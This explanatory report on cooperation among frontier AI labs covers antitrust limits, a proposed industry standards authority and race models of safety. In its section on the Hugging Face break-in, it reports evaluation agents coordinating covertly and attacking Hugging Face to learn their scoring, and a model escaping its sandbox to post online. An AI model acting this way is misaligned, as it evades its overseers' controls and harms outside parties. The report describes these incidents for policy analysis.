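Labs that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition. Agreements that promote technical or economic progress are exempt if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary to achieve it, and the companies do not eliminate competition.

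A 2023 EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. It generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and it does not cover agreements that limit output or sales. The leading labs may well be too large to qualify, and would then have to justify each agreement under the general exception. European law leaves more room than American law for arguments about technical progress, but an agreed pause would be difficult to defend under either system.

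### Is legal doubt a deterrent or an excuse?

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of strict antitrust enforcement, told the American agencies that most of the harm from legal uncertainty is invisible because it consists of projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon. The group gave AI safety as an example, but it cited the March article in Lawfare, so it repeated Felstead's concern without adding new evidence. Because abandoned projects leave few traces, it is hard to tell whether legal uncertainty deterred labs from cooperating or they never wanted to.

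Two examples suggest that legal doubt slows cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked the government for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. The Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year working out with their lawyers what they could exchange, though they eventually reached an agreement.

The labs' record also suggests that they can do a lot without an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the Forum's members exchange warnings about threats. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver implies, because several existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. A lab that wanted to test a competitor's unreleased model could have asked the Justice Department about it years ago.

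The subscribers' suit has made caution more reasonable. The plaintiffs used a request for legal permission as evidence of guilt, so a company's lawyers now have a reason to advise against asking in public. They may also advise executives not to praise a rival's safety proposal. Unfortunately, such advice could make even lawful cooperation harder to arrange.

Uncertainty about antitrust law is a good explanation for why rival labs have not agreed to a pause, but a much weaker one for why they do so little joint research. Most joint research carries little legal risk, and Congress has specifically protected some of it. A lab that cites antitrust law as its reason for not sharing a test or reporting a near-miss should be able to say which rule it might break.

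### How an exemption could shelter a cartel

A slowdown could make AI safer and the labs richer. Suppose three labs each plan to spend $10 billion on new models, mainly to avoid falling behind one another. If they agree to wait a year, they put off $30 billion of spending and keep their customers, who pay the same prices for older models. The labs would have a reason to make this agreement even if the new models were perfectly safe.

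A freeze benefits the leading lab most because it preserves that lab's lead. Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The phrase is meant to reassure companies that being careful won't put them at a disadvantage, but an antitrust lawyer could read it as a promise to shield them from competition.

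Technical cooperation between rivals can leave the public less protected, as antitrust authorities alleged in two cases against carmakers. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American manufacturers, alleging that they had used a programme for sharing research and patents to delay equipment that would reduce pollution. The companies settled without admitting this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

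A joint safety programme could do the same kind of damage if labs agreed not to exceed a comfortable standard, because the public would lose the benefit of competition on safety. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warned against using a good cause as cover for practices that harm consumers, but argued that labs could work together safely with the right antitrust procedures.

Some procedures could make a cartel among labs easier to detect. A safety agreement could set minimum precautions while leaving every lab free to exceed them, and outside lawyers could attend meetings to stop any discussion of prices or launch dates. If labs agreed to a pause, they could publish the test result that triggered it and the conditions for ending it. Someone other than the labs would have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for a pause, because the labs could otherwise declare an emergency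 when it suited their profits.

Even Hanley and Rao, who dismissed the request for an exemption as a ruse, wanted a structure for safety talks while they waited for better leadership in Washington. Amodei now favours legislation to limit the pace of development. If Congress passed such limits, the labs would not need permission to agree on a pause among themselves, and they could no longer choose its length to suit their own product plans.

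## What new joint bodies are proposed?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory organisation that would set safety rules for frontier AI and apply them to its members. It could open within months. Under other proposals, companies or governments would do safety research together in a shared institute, but no frontier lab appears to have committed money or staff to one.

### From an essay to a private plan

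Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the standards body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called on the United States to set it up with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that he had already discussed it with the White House, European officials and competing labs, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year.

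Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the proposal, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would oversee the new body.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of the three labs, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, all favoured outside testing of frontier models before release, and bodies that could limit access to dangerous ones. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* notes that they disagreed about how much power Washington should have.

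The version with federal oversight then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. Trump had signed a different order in June, creating a voluntary 30-day review of new models. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft of that order would have required a 90-day review. The White House reportedly also asked the labs to agree among themselves first. By late September, the labs were going ahead without the government.

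On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the three companies' work on safety. The companies have not confirmed the other details, which come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They said the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is intended to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and would operate without government oversight. They also said the working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive.

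The talks began before Amodei's public call for coordination on 12 September, so the plan was not simply a response to it, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Permission alone would not give the organisation legal power over anyone. The labs do not appear to have announced a launch.

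### The break-in at Hugging Face

Proposals for joint bodies gained urgency in July, when some of the AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

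OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Hugging Face said it had resorted to a Chinese model to defend itself because the safeguards on American models got in the way, according to a Fortune headline in Kahn's newsletter. A standard that rewarded models only for refusing dangerous requests could therefore leave defenders worse off.

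It is unclear how much the break-in shaped the labs' plan. In early September, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that leading companies were pressing for industry-led standards while governments examined recent AI hacking incidents. At that time, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry practices that would develop alongside government oversight. Three weeks later, The Information reported a plan with no government oversight.

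The same summer, OpenAI disclosed a milder case involving a model it had not released. According to Kahn, the model had been told to post a result to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet. It spent an hour finding flaws in the sandbox, then escaped and posted the result. OpenAI paused deployment of the model and developed new safeguards.

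In both cases, the trouble began during OpenAI's own work with its agents, so a review in the weeks before a launch would have come too late to prevent it.

### What the authority would do

The new authority would reportedly set standards for three things: testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

Hassabis's essay has the fullest account of how the testing might work. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". Developers would share these models with the body for review before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, and would look for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get round its safeguards. At first the body would write the tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would write its own and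 keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

Kahn described the review as lasting at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which would let a lab hand over a model a week before launch. METR and Redwood Research needed three weeks just to attack one company's monitoring system. Even a full month would leave little time to fix any problems found in such an exercise, unless the body could also postpone the launch.

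Common rules for incidents could be useful sooner. Labs would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and to whom. The choice of whom to tell matters because the victim of an accident, like Hugging Face, may not belong to any of the labs' joint bodies. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also calls for common incident reporting protocols and for the United States to take the lead.

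The government has begun asking for such reports itself. In October its AI task force told labs to report rogue behaviour by their systems and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The two efforts could work together if the authority wrote a common format and the government received the reports. If labs reported to the authority instead of to officials, the public would be worse off.

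Labs might share more with each other if Congress passed a bill from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. It would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption for exchanging information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. In September an unnamed person said that the annual defence bill now included the measure, but Claims Journal said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

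Certifying auditors would give the authority influence without requiring a large testing staff. It would decide who is competent to examine a frontier model, and the labs would hire from its approved list. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The authority probably will not exist by then, so the need for certification is already pressing.

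A certified auditor can still depend financially on the company it audits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave a bank's securities low ratings risked losing the bank's business.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a trial that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.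 The authority could copy these rules cheaply, but Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a factory for a bad report.

### How FINRA works

The labs' proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its members pay for it, but unlike an ordinary trade association, it has legal backing, and almost any firm that wants to trade securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expelled firms generally have to stop dealing with the public. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, reviews its penalties and inspects FINRA itself.

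| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The labs' reported plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Voluntary at first; later, models would have to pass its tests for sale in the US | Three labs so far, and no law to make others join |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not yet set out |
| Supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
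| Board | Public members outnumber the industry's | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |

The AI authority would therefore lack compulsory membership and a government supervisor. The labs could still sign a contract that allowed it to fine them. But a lab facing a large fine could resign and lose only its good standing, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA usually loses its business.

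The authority would also depend heavily on each member. FINRA is barely affected when one of its 3,000 firms leaves. If three labs split the authority's costs equally, one departure would remove a third of its income, and its staff would know this whenever they judged a founding lab's model.

Even with legal backing, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Kahn quoted Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may favour strict enforcement, but zero is still surprisingly low.

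Fines would have to be far larger to influence a frontier lab. Suppose that skipping a review lets a lab launch a month early and earn an extra $1 billion, and that the authority has a 50% chance of finding out. Only a fine above $2 billion would deter the lab, so the labs would have to agree to penalties hundreds of times larger than the ones Bennett considered too low.

Government supervision also has a legal advantage for the members. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed an exchange to fix its members' commission rates, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates. Hassabis told Axios that he wants the AI body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger becomes serious enough (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A private body that did this without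 government supervision would lack comparable protection, and the subscribers already suing the labs would have a much stronger case.

The SEC would be an odd supervisor because it knows little about AI. At least one other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, though Kahn wrote that the SEC is the only one. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees a private body that sets reliability standards for the power grid. Those standards were voluntary for decades, until Congress made them enforceable after a 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

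The power grid is an encouraging precedent for starting with voluntary rules, but those rules changed only after a disaster. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who runs the non-profit LawZero, wants to avoid that with AI. Kahn reported that Bengio accepted the practical case for Hassabis's approach but called for independent audits of companies' compliance and a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. The labs could commit to such a plan in the authority's founding documents, but only a government could make the rules mandatory.

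ARI, an American advocacy group, would put the government in charge from the start. Under its blueprint, outside bodies could help, including with examinations the government directs, but could never replace the government as the central regulator. If a system still posed a serious threat to the public, the government could ask a court to halt its development or use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* takes a position between ARI's and the labs', arguing that self-regulation can work if the government and other interested groups take part.

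### Proposals for a shared institute

A standards authority can require a test only if a working one exists. The Council on Foreign Relations' July article says there is still no settled science of measuring frontier models. Models quickly reach top scores on existing benchmarks, and a certificate can go out of date when a company updates its system. Several proposals would pool the research needed to fill this gap.

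The best-known proposal is the "AI Safety Project" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues. The project would recruit leading researchers from around the world and give them large amounts of computing power and, through agreements with AI companies, access to advanced models. They would study how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. One argument for the project was that companies are discouraged from paying for such research themselves because others share the benefits.

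Ho and colleagues raised two objections to their own proposal. The project might draw safety researchers away from the frontier labs, where they can see new systems during development and influence how the companies build them. It would also require access to models that the labs have strong reasons to protect. Someone with enough access could steal a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or learn enough about its design to build a copy.

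The first objection has become more serious since 2023. The labs now use AI agents internally long before they release the underlying models, so a researcher who leaves for an institute may lose access to the systems that matter most. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have partly answered the second objection by showing that outsiders can study an unreleased model on the company's own computers without taking a copy away.

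Many later plans use the label "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none could easily afford on its own the machines its physicists wanted. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and bars it from military work.

Comparing the AI plans to CERN makes them look better than they are. Physicists went to CERN because it had the best equipment, but in AI the private labs already have the best equipment, so an institute would have to match it or borrow it. Particle accelerators also don't compete for customers, so CERN's members lose very little by being open.

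The comparison to CERN is also used for projects with very different aims. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a European plan for AI investment to CERN. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", large computing centres where European companies and scientists could train very large models. Such centres could support safety research, but their main purpose is to help Europe compete. A safety institute within a project like this would have to fight for its share of the space, budget and staff.

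At the other extreme, *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes that a single international institution develop advanced AI while governments enforce a ban on everyone else doing so. This would solve the problem of access, since the institution would own the only frontier models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not address whether the ban was politically feasible, and the ban would require existing labs to give up their main business.

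Belfield's joint megaproject, described earlier, would attract companies by offering them scarce chips instead of banning them from the field. Belfield thought institutions on this scale might take years or decades to build. If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, a project that takes a decade will arrive too late to influence the most important decisions.

The Council on Foreign Relations' July article makes a smaller and more practical proposal. It would separate defining "safe" from building the tools to test for it. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for the definitions, while the labs would fund shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks. Any evaluator could then use the tools. This resembles SEMATECH's later work with suppliers.

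### What would make an institute weak or strong?

Readers will learn more about a shared institute from a few clauses in its founding agreement than from its name and budget. The table gives a weak and a strong version of each clause.

| Design choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Each lab decides what to show, one release at a time | A contract guarantees access to every model above a set capability, during training and internal use |
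| Computing power | Labs lend spare capacity and can take it back | The institute controls its own, with funding fixed for several years |
| Secondment of researchers | Short visits by whoever the labs can spare | Leading researchers for about two years, with a guaranteed job to return to |
| Right to publish | Each lab must approve anything about its models | The institute publishes after a fixed delay, and someone independent rules on requests to remove details |
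| Governance | One seat per lab, each with a veto | An independent majority that sets the research programme |
| Membership | Founders choose whom to invite | Published criteria, with a right of appeal |

Access matters most, because without it the institute can study only older models. Companies now usually grant access at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Guaranteed access would stop a lab from withholding a model it was worried about, but it would also make the institute an even more tempting target for thieves than METR is. Leaving each model on its owner's computers and sending researchers there, as METR does at Anthropic, would reduce the risk of theft. The owner could then watch what the researchers did and might learn to anticipate their tests, but keeping the weights in one place is worth that drawback.

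The main limit on the institute's computing power would be money. If one advanced chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 10,000 of them cost about $175 million for a year. The $90 million that the Frontier Model Forum's six members would pay under SEMATECH's formula would rent only about 5,000, with nothing left for salaries. Those chips would be enough for many useful experiments on smaller models, though some results might not hold for larger ones. Borrowing chips from the labs would be cheaper, but the labs would probably want them back whenever they were preparing a launch, which is when the institute would have the most to test.

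Ho and colleagues' warning about drawing researchers away from the labs applies most directly to staffing, and SEMATECH's trouble in borrowing the best engineers suggests that the labs would resist lending theirs. Joint appointments would help, because a researcher who spent three days a week at the institute and two at the lab could keep up with new models and still influence the lab's decisions. But the researcher would also find it harder to keep the two employers' secrets apart, so joint appointments suit work on shared tests better than work on a competitor's unreleased model.

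A right to publish needs a deadline, because a lab can bury a finding by repeatedly asking for more time. Software security has a good precedent in Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products and generally gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A safety institute could do the same for weaknesses in models. Some findings, such as a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous, should stay secret for longer. A lab shouldn't be the only judge of which findings those are, because it will be tempted to include ones that embarrass it.

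Independent board members are a partial safeguard. FINRA's public governors outnumber the industry's, yet the Council on Foreign Relations notes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities. In AI this could happen quickly, because many of the people qualified to serve have worked for a lab, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. An institute's board could require members to sell such shares and to wait a year or two before joining a lab. Funding matters as much as membership, because a board that has to ask three companies for next year's budget has less freedom than one that already has five years' funding.

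Membership has already caused trouble for the standards authority. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta does not object to every common commitment, though, since it has signed the White House Accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

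Under Hassabis's proposal, any organisation whose model scored high enough on benchmarks would count as a frontier lab, whatever its country and whether or not it published its models openly. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. This is fairer than letting the founders invite members, provided that the founders don't also choose the benchmarks. The benchmarks could miss a specialised model that scored poorly on general tests but was unusually good at designing viruses.

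The rule would also bring in Chinese labs. One of them, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July, which, Kahn reported, almost equals the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A joint body that left Moonshot out would have no influence over one of the most capable models in the world. But American labs would be much less willing to show their unreleased models to an institute with Chinese members, and the US government would probably forbid it.

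An institute could share different things with different members. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, compared areas of research by how far cooperation might spread dangerous abilities or expose sensitive information. It found that shared protocols and ways of verifying what other developers are doing may be suitable areas for cooperation even between rival countries. Chinese labs could join that work, while a smaller group with tighter security could study unreleased models.

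## Does joint safety research slow the race or speed it up?

A joint body would affect how its members compete as well as what they know. Working together might make labs less hostile to each other, but it would also show them how close their rivals are. It would make powerful AI systems safer to build, which would make labs more tempted to build them quickly. In most models of these effects, better safety research still lowers the total risk, but competition can offset part of that reduction.

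### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

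A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. It cuts safety until the two effects balance. How far it goes depends on what the teams know:

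- If they know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk.
- If they know everyone's capability, the winner's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by e.

Safety has a maximum of 1 in each case. When capabilities are public and e = 1, a team that leads by 0.9 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while a team that leads by 0.3 has a 70% chance. If the team with the smaller lead were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by abandoning precautions.

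These are the chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

More enmity between rivals raises the danger here. So does adding more rivals, unless skill matters much more than corner-cutting and capabilities are private. In that case, extra teams make a weak, reckless winner less likely.

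The rule that public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk also has an exception. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects. A consortium might do some of this, but its members would also learn about each other's progress. Suppose two labs start with private capabilities and an enmity (e) of 1, which gives a risk of 33%. A consortium then makes their capabilities public. The risk falls to 23% if the consortium also halves enmity, but rises to 38% if enmity falls only to 0.9. Enmity has to fall by about a quarter to keep the risk from rising. With five labs, a fall of about 2% is enough, because the risk is already so high that disclosure adds little.

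### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a model in which the team with the best score always wins. They called a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. They found that public knowledge of rivals' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close.

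Emery-Xu and colleagues studied states, and their examples come from the Cold War. In the 1950s the United States believed Soviet boasts about long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed publicly that the race was close, which made the United States hurry.

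The contest between frontier labs does not look very decisive so far, which favours disclosure. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November, and customers can switch. The race could become more decisive if a lab can use slightly better AI to speed up its own research.

Disclosure also looks better when labs can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can keep to the safe pace and threaten to race if the other speeds up.

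If the hazard is constant once firms pass the safe level, pacing together pays when that hazard is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Suppose that at full speed α is 50% a year and β is 30%. If safety advances at half of full speed, pacing pays only when racing carries a hazard of at least 10% a year. If joint research raises g to 0.8, the threshold falls to 4%, because firms give up less growth by staying at the safe pace.

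In this model, better safety research therefore makes restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it. Two firms may still race if each expects the other to, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

Secrecy weakens the threat that holds the firms back. If rivals can't see a new model until its release, a firm can build a lead before they react. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by tracking progress inside a lab. METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research provided some of this tracking, though Anthropic redacted parts of it.

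Armstrong and colleagues were more pessimistic about disclosure mainly because the teams in their model choose once and can't respond. Real labs can respond within weeks or months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic unless progress becomes extremely fast. A consortium would do best to reveal each lab's pace of progress but not its methods.

A lab that learns it is behind may also become reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and links their unsafe choices to falling behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) has a related result for states, in which a capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader may gamble on a risky technology, while a weak or less hostile one waits. Neither paper is direct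 evidence about companies, but both suggest that a consortium should worry about the lab in third or fourth place as well as the leader.

### When better brakes encourage faster driving

Joint research can also change the speed of the race by making speed less dangerous. Suppose each unit of speed adds 2 percentage points of risk and the labs move at speed 5, for a total risk of 10%. A new method then halves the risk per unit.

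| Labs' response | Speed | Risk per unit | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Double their speed | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| More than double it | 12 | 1% | 12% |

Safety improvements can lead people to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Drivers with seat belts, for example, may drive a little faster, which usually reduces the benefit of the belt without eliminating it. Competition makes the effect stronger, because a lab that uses the whole improvement to reduce risk may lose customers to one that uses it to develop AI faster.

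Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, described how competition could completely cancel out the benefit of a safety breakthrough. In the model, firms choose between safety and performance. A breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, which can lead firms to attempt higher levels. Total risk can even rise, but only under assumptions that the group thought highly unlikely to hold in practice.

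Whether safety improvements reduce risk depends on whether firms have room to speed up. If firms already operate close to the highest performance they can achieve, they can't easily trade extra safety for more performance, so every safety improvement reduces risk. Small improvements therefore reduce risk more reliably when firms are reckless. More careful firms have been limiting performance, and a small safety improvement may persuade them to increase it.

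Stafford and colleagues found the same problem among states. When rivals are avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer can tempt them to deploy it. If they are not very hostile to each other, the improvement must be larger to reduce total risk. A consortium that improved relations between labs would probably still do good, because enmity never lowers risk in this model. But the labs should not assume that the benefits of friendlier relations and slightly better safeguards will add up.

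Frontier labs fall somewhere between these extremes. The supply of chips limits how fast they can train models, and a new alignment method doesn't give them more chips. But they decide how long to test a model, when to release it and how much freedom to give AI agents inside the company. Better safeguards could lead them to take more risk in all three decisions.

Gan illustrates the effect with a model in which three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs would respond by spending 61% of their computing power on capability research, so the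 risk would fall only to 66%. This response cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk, and up to about a third when safety research improves more.

Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. The direction of the result is more useful than its size. Competition reduces the benefit of better safety research, but most of the benefit remains.

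In the model, extra safety research also lowers the risk much less than a limit on pace does. Raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk to 54%. A shared limit on pace lowers it to 6%, although the period then takes 69 months instead of 18. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk is still 57%. The White House Accord covers controls and audits but not pace, so Gan did not expect it to slow the race.

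Labs could also weaken the race by sharing much more than safety research. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledged that real labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever they published. A consortium that shares only safety methods avoids those problems, but it does not reduce the prize for winning.

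The money labs save by pooling research also has a mixed effect. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), making inputs such as computing power cheaper can increase safety or reduce it, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing power. Subsidising a developer often helps if it is much more careful than its rivals, but can be harmful if it is only somewhat more careful. A consortium could avoid part of this problem by giving its members computing time only for agreed experiments, so they couldn't use it for their next model.

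### Research that makes models both safer and more useful

Some safety methods speed up development directly because they also improve a model's performance. The best-known example, training from human feedback, came from joint research by two rival labs, OpenAI and DeepMind. Their researchers, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained to earn high scores from that model. After about 900 comparisons it could do a backflip, even though nobody had written a formula for a good one.

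Training AI systems with human feedback was safety research, because it offered a way to give them goals that people can recognise but can't easily define. It also made language models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model it had trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, launched that November, was trained with the same approach, and its success greatly intensified the race. Bucknall and colleagues give human feedback as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

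We can't blame the 2017 collaboration for everything that followed. OpenAI developed the commercial product on its own, and another company might have found a similar method a little later. Christiano has argued that if the technique had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and the jump would have been more abrupt when they discovered what it could do. This is plausible, but a delay of even a year would have given safety researchers and governments more time to prepare.

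Extra capability can sometimes make more safety practical. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* concludes that capability research lets a reasonable developer in a hurry adopt more safety measures. For example, a lab with a very useful model might accept slower answers in return for better monitoring. The argument is weaker for a lab whose closest rival has made the same advance, since customers will compare the two products.

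Labs also find it hard to tell whether a method has made a model safer or only more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined language models' results on ordinary tests into one capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores correlated closely with capability, including those for ethical knowledge and for avoiding common falsehoods, so a lab could report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. Not all safety scores rose with capability. More capable models, for instance, had more of the knowledge needed to make weapons. The models in the study are now old, so the exact correlations may no longer hold.

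Later work at Anthropic found another way safety scores can mislead. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases that closely resembled a test of misbehaviour. The models did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas also cut misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, although the situations in the training and the test were very different.

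Before funding a method, a consortium could check whether the method makes a model safer than equally capable models, and whether the improvement shows up in tests the researchers did not train for. A method that passes both checks may still make the model easier to sell. Rejecting it for that reason alone would be a mistake, because labs are most likely to use safety methods that require no sacrifice.

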